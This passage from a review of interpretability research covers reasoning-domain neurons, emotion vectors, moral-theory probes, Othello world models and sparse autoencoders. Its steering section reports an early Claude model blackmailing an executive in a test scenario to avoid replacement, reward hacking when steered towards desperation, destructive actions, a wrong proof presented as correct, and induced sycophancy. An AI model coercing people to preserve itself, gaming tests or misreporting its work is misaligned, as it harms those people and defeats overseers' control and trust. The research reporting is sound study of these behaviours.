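This control is weaker than it looks, though, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the answers differ, so in GPT-2 there were few differences to trace. The three kinds of reasoning would probably not have separated in GPT-2 even if shared vocabulary explains why they separate in the larger models. GPT-2 is also far smaller and may represent the subject matter less well.

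In the other control, they measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the domains less well than grouping them by neurons. The best measure, a network that encodes the meaning of whole sentences, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted overlap between tasks whose prompts were equally similar, but the effect was 0.14 with the best measure of meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with three cruder ones. A better measure might reduce it further. But problems that call for the same reasoning usually have similar meanings, so this control may also remove part of a real effect.

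A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes what the model has to do with it. Kisako and colleagues did this for arithmetic in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, comparing circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can do most of a task by themselves. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar. The circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words was much less like the one for calculating it. The separation wasn't complete, since in Llama-3.1-8B the spelling circuit could also do a fair amount of the calculation. But the results are good evidence that calculation has its own mechanisms beyond those that respond to digits.

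The social and physical domains need the same treatment. A prompt could say that Wei dropped Ali's favourite vase on a stone floor, then ask either what happened to the vase or how Ali feels. If the model uses different neurons for the two questions, the difference can't come from the words describing the scene, because they are the same in both prompts.

### Other tasks, other domains

Han and colleagues included no tasks on music or finding one's way around, so their algorithm could not have found a domain for either. They also assigned tasks to domains mainly from neuroscientists' general knowledge of each brain network, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner. For instance, they count judging whether an action is moral as social reasoning. The tasks are also less varied in some domains than in others. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are versions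 of the same few operations, in symbols or words and with two or three numbers, and such near-duplicates raise the average overlap within a domain.

Finer tests may show that the formal domain has separate parts. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, searched for the fewest directions at one layer that a model needs to judge simple conditional arguments, such as the invalid argument "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool." In the middle layers, two directions were enough for Qwen3-8B and one for Gemma-4-12B. When the researchers removed these directions, accuracy on the arguments fell from 99% to 51%, about chance, while performance on multiplication and factual knowledge hardly changed. When they kept only these directions, the model could still judge the arguments but failed the other tasks.

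This is a clean dissociation between logic and arithmetic, but it may concern only the result of the reasoning. A single direction can easily represent "valid" or "invalid", but it probably couldn't contain all the steps that lead to that verdict. The directions also come from layers near the point where a probe can first read whether the argument is valid. If they store only the verdict, removing them would ruin performance on logic without affecting multiplication, even if the model used the same mechanisms for both up to that point. Kean and Boix-Adsera ruled out the simpler explanation that the directions only represent the answer labels "1" and "2", because the model could still use those labels for other questions. Performance on deductions with several steps fell under both interventions, so such deductions seem to need more than these directions provide.

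### Grammar and the other uses of language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws a broader line, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as writing "the keys are" and not "the keys is". Functional competence is what a speaker needs to do things with language, including reasoning, knowledge of the world and understanding other people. ("Formal" here refers to the form of language. Formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, belongs to functional competence.)

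Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for formal and functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If models had a unified language network, the circuits for formal tasks, which test grammar and word meaning, should have overlapped heavily. The median overlap between two formal tasks was 0.15, only slightly above the 0.11 between a formal and a functional task.

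Another measure separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another and scored the result on a scale where 0 means no success and 1 means the full model's performance. Formal circuits had a median score of 0.11 on other formal tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A clustering algorithm applied to these scores put all five formal tasks in one cluster. But even 0.11 is low, so the circuit for one formal task recovers little of the model's performance on another.

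The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 50, so their overlap is 50 / 1,950, or 2.6%. If those 50 have most of the effect, each circuit could still do much of the other's task. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't show that two mechanisms are independent.

Circuit size probably explains much of the difference from Han and colleagues' results. Hanna and colleagues made each circuit large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance, so it had to include general machinery that many tasks use. Every circuit they found included all the feed-forward blocks. A list of the top 0.1% of neurons leaves out most of this general machinery. In the 2026 study's figures, the contrast between domains fades as the lists get longer, so the two sets of results are compatible.

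The choice of tasks also matters. Three of the eight language tasks in the 2026 study test agreement between a noun and words like "this" or "those", whereas Hanna and colleagues used five quite different formal tasks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found common units for several kinds of agreement. Agreement may therefore match a mechanism in these models better than "language" does.

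### Units that respond and units that matter

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, failed to separate social from mathematical reasoning in 11 language models and five models that also process images. They used the contrast localizer, a method neuroscientists use to find brain networks by comparing activity in two conditions that should differ only in the ability of interest. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mind. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

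They then switched off the 1% of units that responded most, by setting them to zero, and tested the models on established benchmarks. Switching off these units did no more harm than switching off random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, switching off the units that responded least did significantly more harm. On all three social benchmarks, switching off the units from the mathematics localizer also hurt performance more than switching off those from the social localizer.

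This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2026 result, because the two methods select different things. A localizer finds units that respond differently to two kinds of text. A unit might respond to false-belief stories because they contain names and the word "thinks", yet have no influence on the answer. Attribution patching would give such a unit a score of zero. Twenty stories are also very few for picking out 1% of a model's units, since many units will respond differently to the two sets by chance.

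Setting units to zero is also a problem because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, a few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A localizer can easily select these units, and zeroing them may severely impair the model on any task. The damage here does seem to have been general. The negative result is therefore better evidence against this use of localizers than against separate mechanisms for social and mathematical reasoning. The social domain still has little support, because the ablations in the 2026 study were also least convincing there.

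### Other minds and implied meaning

People ordinarily count understanding hints, irony and indirect requests as part of knowing a language. If someone asks whether Anna is a good cook and hears "She has a lovely kitchen", they will probably conclude that she isn't. This ability, which linguists call pragmatics, seems to require guessing what the speaker intends, which would place it with theory of mind rather than grammar.

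Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68, and accuracy on theory of mind predicted accuracy on pragmatics better than general language ability did. Such a correlation could still come from a general improvement in reasoning, so they also examined the internal workings of 20 of the models.

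They used localizers with 100 new stories for each condition, on subjects including false beliefs, bargaining games and moral responsibility. Switching off the units that responded most harmed performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the same number of units that responded least. The larger set of stories may explain why they found an effect that Jamaa and colleagues did not, although they also used different comparison units.

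Tsvilodub and colleagues found only a small effect specific to the social units. On the scale of their statistical model, switching off those units lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25, only 0.06 more than switching off the comparison units did. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07. Three of the eight localizers produced most of the result. One based on communicative intentions, which should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, didn't show the expected extra harm. The researchers also couldn't establish that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability.

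Still, the finding is consistent with the separation of language from social reasoning, because the language tasks in the 2026 study covered grammar and the categories that words belong to, not hints or irony. In these models, grammar may therefore be fairly separate from the understanding of other minds and implied meaning closer to it, which would split the everyday category of language.

The shared machinery may not be social, however. When Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the units from two of their main localizers, the models also got worse at entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The harm was similar to that for theory of mind and pragmatics. Many false-belief problems involve someone who doesn't know that an object has moved, so a model must track the object as well as the belief. The 2026 study had no domain for entity tracking. Adding problems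 that involve boxes and their contents but no people would show whether such problems group with the social tasks, the physical tasks or neither.

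## Emotions and moral theories: categories the training text describes

A probe that finds anger or utilitarianism inside a language model, like one that finds lying, may show only that the model has learned the concept, since its training text includes novels with angry characters and textbooks that explain utilitarianism. This is much less of a problem for grammar, because a model has to use grammar to write a sentence, whereas it can describe anger well without being in any state that resembles anger. Interventions on the model therefore matter more than probes for emotions and moral theories.

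### A vector for each of 171 emotions

In April 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes their method and repeats part of it on another model. Claude first wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations.

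Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards. For each emotion, they took the mean for the stories about that emotion and subtracted the mean for all the stories. Every topic occurs equally often with every emotion, so the topics cancel out. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflect general features of text.

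The 171 vectors vary most along two directions that resemble dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions: valence, which is how pleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated it is. "Furious" ranks high on arousal and "serene" ranks low. The first principal component accounted for about 27% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. The second accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

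Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the same emotion vector is active whether the situation in the text is a fictional character's, the user's or the model's own. People can usually tell the difference between being afraid and reading about someone who is afraid. A fear vector that is active in both cases looks more like a concept of fear than a state of fear.

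### Replications and word statistics

Hollowell applied the procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Claude wrote a new set to the same design. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variation and correlated with pleasantness at 0.72. The second accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67.

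These figures are close to the original ones, but Hollowell counts only valence as replicated. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the second component's median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43, and in the first 27 layers arousal had no stable position. Hollowell also cites Sinie van der Ben and colleagues' study of two other open models, in which the arousal correlation peaked at about 0.2 with one set of stories and above 0.4 with another.

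Gemma's base model has only learned to predict text, so the arrangement of its emotion vectors can't come from training a chatbot to have a personality. Much of it doesn't require the network's layers either. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. Hollowell averaged these lists over the tokens of each story, which ignores word order, and built emotion vectors from the averages. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The first component had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness, but the second had only 0.18 with arousal. Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury had found a similar contrast in 2016 in word vectors learned from which words occur together, where pleasantness was among the leading components and arousal wasn't.

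The valence axis partly reflects vocabulary, because sad stories share words with other sad texts. The model's layers strengthen this axis and produce most of the arousal axis.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell compared six Gemma 2 models, with and without instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests:

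| Model | Variation on the first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation of the second component with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |

Valence is about equally clear at every size. Each time, tuning slightly raised the correlation for valence and lowered the one for arousal, but no change reached the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance. The larger models spread the variation over more directions. Size may not explain this, since Google trained the two smaller models partly on the output of a larger one.

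Hollowell also fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's, leaving out a fifth of the emotions at a time. The map nearly always placed an omitted emotion closer to its own counterpart than to any of the other 170. The models' vectors therefore seem to match in detail, even in how "afraid" differs from "frightened". That detail may come from how Claude happened to word its stories about each emotion, since all the models were given the same stories and maps between vectors built from the fixed token lists never failed.

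### Separate emotions or continuous dimensions

Some psychologists treat fear and anger as distinct categories, and others treat them as regions of a continuous space. The vectors don't fit a space with only two dimensions. In the 27B base model, valence and arousal together account for about 40% of the variation. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions matter:

PR = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

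Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variation. Two equal components give a ratio of 2, and ten equal ones give 10. The first three shares in this model are 0.267, 0.134 and 0.116. None of the remaining shares can be larger than the third, so the ratio must be between about 6 and 10.

Valence and arousal don't capture all of the difference between anger and fear. "Outraged" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they lie in the same quarter of the valence-arousal plane. Yet when Hollowell used an algorithm to sort the 171 vectors into ten families, anger and fear formed separate families, which were among the most stable.

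The finer categories are less stable. When Hollowell repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the results agreed with an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.69, and words such as "bored" and "infatuated" moved between families from run to run. The vectors for near-synonyms also responded to much the same passages in ordinary documents. Hollowell took the 20 strongest responses of each of 16 fear vectors, 320 in all. They came from only 72 different places in the text, and the group behaved like a single detector for a racing heart.

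Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, examined how Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B represent emotions in Reddit comments. In 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, the arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the arrangement uses, was about 17 for 20 emotions, out of a maximum of 19. Their measure of distance probably inflates this figure. They defined the distance between two emotions as a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart, and the average accuracy in Gemma was above 90%. When accuracy is almost perfect for every pair, all the emotions are almost equally far apart, and 20 equidistant points spread equally across 19 dimensions.

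A third approach uses sparse autoencoders. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, collected the features that respond to words associated with 26 emotions in English and Chinese. The emotions formed overlapping clusters, with gradients of valence and arousal across them. But the English collection for Gemma-2-9B contained 8,249 of the roughly 16,000 features in the dictionary, which is far too broad to identify a mechanism for emotion.

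Together, these results best fit a few broad families of emotion, such as anger, fear and joy, organised partly by valence. The human words for these families match the model's representations better than the 171 finer terms do.

### What steering adds

None of this shows that the vectors affect what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested that in a fictional workplace. IT Brief New Zealand describes how the model learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to zero.

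Steering towards "desperate" also increased reward hacking, in which a model passes a test with a trick instead of doing the task. According to The Decoder, the model's reasoning sometimes stayed methodical and showed no visible emotion while it cheated. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated.

The cheating is important because the vector changed the model's choice without changing its composed tone. The model may still be predicting what a desperate character would do, but even then the concept of desperation organises its behaviour, as the concept of lying might.

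It is less clear that desperation is the right name for what the vector controls. Peiris proposes that models represent features of a situation, such as how few options remain and whether anyone is watching. Writers tend to describe a situation with few options in the language of desperation, so the "desperate" vector would pick up part of this representation. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. Steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as steering towards "paranoia". In another episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable, and the "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented a wrong proof.

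The last example fits either account, since people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. A desperate person can act calmly, so the composed cheating doesn't count against an emotional cause either, although Peiris thinks it does. The effect of "perfectionist" is more informative, because it suggests that caution matters and that several vectors can produce caution.

The two accounts may also be closer than Peiris suggests. Many psychologists hold that people's emotions arise from appraisal, that is, from judging whether a situation is new, relevant to their concerns or under their control. On that view, a representation of having no options left would be part of desperation. An experimenter could separate the emotion from the predicament by keeping each story's plot and the number of options left the same, and changing only whether the character reacts with desperation or calm. Anthropic's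 design fixed the topic but let Claude invent a worse predicament for the desperate characters.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that a system without a body or conscious feelings could have emotions, but they think it would need to interpret situations flexibly and then reorganise its processing, the way fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They argue that a consistent fear vector looks like a learned concept, because brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. But averaging 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much the stories differ, so we can't tell from its existence how much they vary.

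They also argue that a model's emotion vectors don't reorganise its processing, since each pass through the network has a fixed structure. That doesn't seem to follow, because even with a fixed structure, the earlier tokens a transformer draws on depend on its activations. Steering a model towards fear could therefore make it attend more to threats in the text, and researchers could measure whether it does.

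Steering can also help show whether separate emotions or dimensions such as valence and arousal better explain a model's behaviour. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, according to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*. In Llama, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that raising arousal increased sycophancy and lowering arousal reduced it. Calm is a state of low arousal, so arousal can't explain both results in the same way. A more direct test would be to steer one model with two emotions that have the same valence and arousal, such as a kind of anger and a kind of fear. If only the fear vector led to blackmail, the separate categories would matter to behaviour.

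Removing emotion directions has had much smaller effects than adding them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models and deleted them while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did when they deleted random directions with an equally large change to the activations. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and wasn't statistically significant. So these models depend little on the emotion directions even for judging sentiment, much as Gemma depended little on its preference direction for choosing between tasks.

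### Probes for five moral theories

Moral theories are also well represented in training text. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent them separately or reduce ethics to one scale from bad to good. They used a set of scenarios called ETHICS, which has a part for each of five approaches, and gave each part its own question:

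| Approach | What it emphasises | Question put to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Duties and rules | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Consequences for well-being | Which of two scenarios is preferable? |
| Virtue ethics | Character | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Fairness | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense morality | Ordinary intuition | Is this morally acceptable? |

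The models had 4 to 72 billion parameters and answered A or B. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on each part to predict the correct answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best accuracy ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. The probes worked unevenly on the other parts. A deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, but a commonsense probe was only 51% accurate on justice, where guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single dimension.

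The questions differ too much to support that conclusion. Suppose a model had only one signal, for good and bad behaviour. The correct answer to the virtue question is yes when someone returns a lost wallet and the trait is "honest", but also when someone steals a wallet and the trait is "dishonest". A probe based on the signal would therefore fail on this question, even though the model had no separate representation of virtue. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the other parts scored close to chance on virtue.

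The probes also depend on wording. When Xu and colleagues rephrased scenarios without changing their meaning, the predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. A probe may therefore have learned the typical phrasing of right and wrong answers in each part of ETHICS.

Differences between models don't settle the matter either. Commonsense probes failed unusually widely in a DeepSeek model, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its Chinese training may explain this. But Qwen's models also come from a Chinese company, and their most isolated category was virtue rather than commonsense.

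Another of their experiments looked for conflict between theories. They ran the deontology and utilitarianism probes on the same scenarios and calculated

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is the confidence of each. If p_d is 0.9 and p_u is 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They then asked for ten answers per scenario. In three models, answers varied more when the conflict was high, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36.

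A conflict between duty and consequences in the model would produce this behavior, but so would differences in difficulty between scenarios, which Xu and colleagues didn't control for. Each probe was also trained on a different question, so any scenario has a format that was missing from at least one probe's training data. Some of the measured conflict may just be that probe's errors.

### Changing a verdict and changing a choice

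Emotions and moral theories do equally well on the first test for a match, since probes can read both from activations. They seem to differ most in how steering affects models. Steering with emotion vectors changed whether Claude blackmailed someone. When Xu and colleagues steered along their probes' directions, the models became more likely to choose A or B because of its position, but their moral judgments didn't become more accurate.

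This comparison is biased against the moral theories in two ways. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with differences in means, whereas Xu and colleagues used the directions of trained probes, which often steer badly even when the probes predict accurately. Accuracy was also the wrong measure of steering. A direction for "acceptable" should push every verdict towards "acceptable", which corrects some mistakes and creates others. On a balanced set of scenarios, accuracy could stay the same even if the direction completely controlled the model's judgment. The effect on position is stronger evidence against the probes because it suggests they had partly learned which letter the model was about to write.

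We therefore don't yet know whether moral theories match anything in the models. A fairer experiment would use one question and independently vary whether a rule is followed and whether the outcome is good. For example, four stories could cover every combination of a nurse telling a patient the truth or lying, and the patient recovering or getting worse. The difference in means between the honest and dishonest versions would give a direction for rules, and the difference between good and bad outcomes would give one for consequences. If the two mechanisms are separate, removing the rule direction should make the model's verdicts depend less on whether the nurse lied, without changing how much they depend on what happened to the patient.

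Even that result would not amount to finding deontology or utilitarianism in a model. Most people give some weight to both promises and consequences without holding either theory, and the theories are accounts of what makes an act right, not of how people decide. To match utilitarianism, a model's verdicts would have to follow the consequences even when a rule required something else and nobody had mentioned the theory.

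## Finding features without naming the categories first

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose a human category, labelled examples of it, and looked for something in the activations that matched the labels. A probe trained this way may show that activations separate anger from fear, but it can't show that the model groups the same texts in some other way, because none of the labels correspond to that grouping. Labels can also mislead researchers about how a model stores information it does have. The clearest example is the Othello-playing model that Goldstein and Levinstein use in their case for internal representation.

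### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves without the board positions. Even so, only 0.01% of the model's top predictions for the next move were illegal.

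Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. The 1.7% error rate mentioned earlier came from a more flexible probe with a hidden layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were then up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for colours.

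A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a linear probe scores each disc as

score = am + bt + c

The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also average c. So no cut-off can put both black cases above it and both white cases below it. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be correct about 76% of the time, which is close to the linear probes' accuracy.

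The categories "mine" and "yours" are useful for the model's task. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, the model has to predict moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's.

To check that the model uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, versus 2.72 without the intervention. The researchers also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. But the board doesn't explain everything, because late in the game the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read.

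The result seems to hold for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned the board layout, with very similar features.

Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions". In Othello, someone thought of better labels, and the rules of the game made them easy to justify. Nobody has comparable rules for dishonesty or fear, so a method that produces the categories itself would help.

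### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation x from a few features in its dictionary, in two steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature a strength, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ). Most strengths should be zero.
2. The decoder has a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each feature, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make this quantity small over a large body of text:

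loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose λ to set how much it counts. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.)

Suppose a model represents "blue" by adding (1, 0) to its activation and "square" by adding (0, 1), so a blue square has the activation (1, 1). If λ is 0.1 and b is zero, three possible descriptions have these losses:

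| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" at 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| "Blue" at 1 and "square" at 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Blue square" at 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The third description uses a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71). It has the lowest loss, although the model in this example represents colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination, which can give a lower loss. So a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better account of the model's own categories.

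Nobody labels the text beforehand, but people or other language models still apply human categories afterward, when they read the passages that activate a feature most and name it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking these names by measuring how much better an explanation predicts the feature's activity on new text than an uninformed guess does.

Othello is a useful test of the method because researchers know what the model should represent. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, earlier work looked for single features that identified the state of one square and found them for only 33 of the 192 possible states. That search assumed that one feature should correspond to one square, but a feature might instead stand for a pattern across several squares. Without the probes, a researcher might have mistaken the low count for evidence that the model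 hardly represented the board. The paper therefore tests whether all the features together can reconstruct the board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders, finding that they give a more robust picture of compositional features in an Othello model than linear probes do.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would be a neutral list of a model's own categories. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the units in such a list would have to be unique (there is only one such list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2 small, with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

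To test whether a dictionary was complete, researchers added features to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now counted twice. Features whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, twice the rise for the larger one.

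To test whether features were atomic or could be broken into smaller parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation. The resulting dictionary had only 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, another language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries about the size of the second one.

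The first result seems stronger than the second. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be a combination of anything more general. A category can also be real even if it can be divided into parts. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but is still a natural kind. A feature for lying could split into "false statement" and "intent to deceive" and still pick out something that matters to the model's behaviour.

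### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also tend to lose general categories. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks, which a larger one may replace with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. The model may well use the general category, but no single feature represents it any more, and it appears only in what the directions for the specific marks have in common.

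In feature absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one responded to words such as "she" and "girl" and to female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. The sparsity penalty explains this, as it does the blue square. If the "Lily" feature's direction already includes the general female component, activating the general feature as well only adds to the penalty.

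A safety researcher could make a serious mistake by treating the inactivity of a feature named "deception" as evidence of honesty. The feature might not activate on a common kind of lie, such as denying an error, because a more specific feature had absorbed that case.

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by nesting dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

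loss = |x − x̂₂₀₄₈|² + |x − x̂₆₁₄₄|² + … + |x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆|²

The early features can't rely on the later ones, so they have to cover general patterns without gaps. The researchers tested this with the first letters of words. With about 40 features active per token, the absorption rate was 0.49 in a standard autoencoder and 0.05 in the nested one. The standard autoencoder needed about three features to represent each first letter, while the nested one needed one. The nested features explained slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70% compared with 72% for the standard ones.

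So at least some of the trouble comes from the training method and is weak evidence about language models. But first letters are an unusually clear-cut category, and the researchers still had to choose the five sizes. The nesting also favours the features that help most with reconstruction, which needn't be the ones the model uses to decide what to write.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found a problem with the usual test for matching general features to specific ones. The test counts one feature as the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. A feature for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", counted as the parent of a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it happened to be weakly active on the political words too. Cao and colleagues added a second condition, that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct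 the child's concept, and built an autoencoder in which a child can be active only when its parent is. This autoencoder found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did. However, each feature in the tree has only one parent, and "Einstein" seems to belong equally under scientists, Germans and famous people.

### Whether there is a single correct division

If the list of features changes with the size of the dictionary, and a researcher chooses that size, then sparse autoencoders haven't found a uniquely correct division. The clustering of reasoning tasks into four domains had a similar weakness, because the researchers set the number of groups. Such a division may still exist, and autoencoders may be the wrong tool for finding it. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one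 that suits their task.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* gives a reason to doubt that the question has one answer. A unit is monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but researchers use at least five tests of this, and a unit can pass one and fail another. The paper treats two as definitive. The unit must match a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". On this view, "punctuation mark" can be a good unit for explaining why a model starts a new clause but too coarse for explaining why it wrote a comma.

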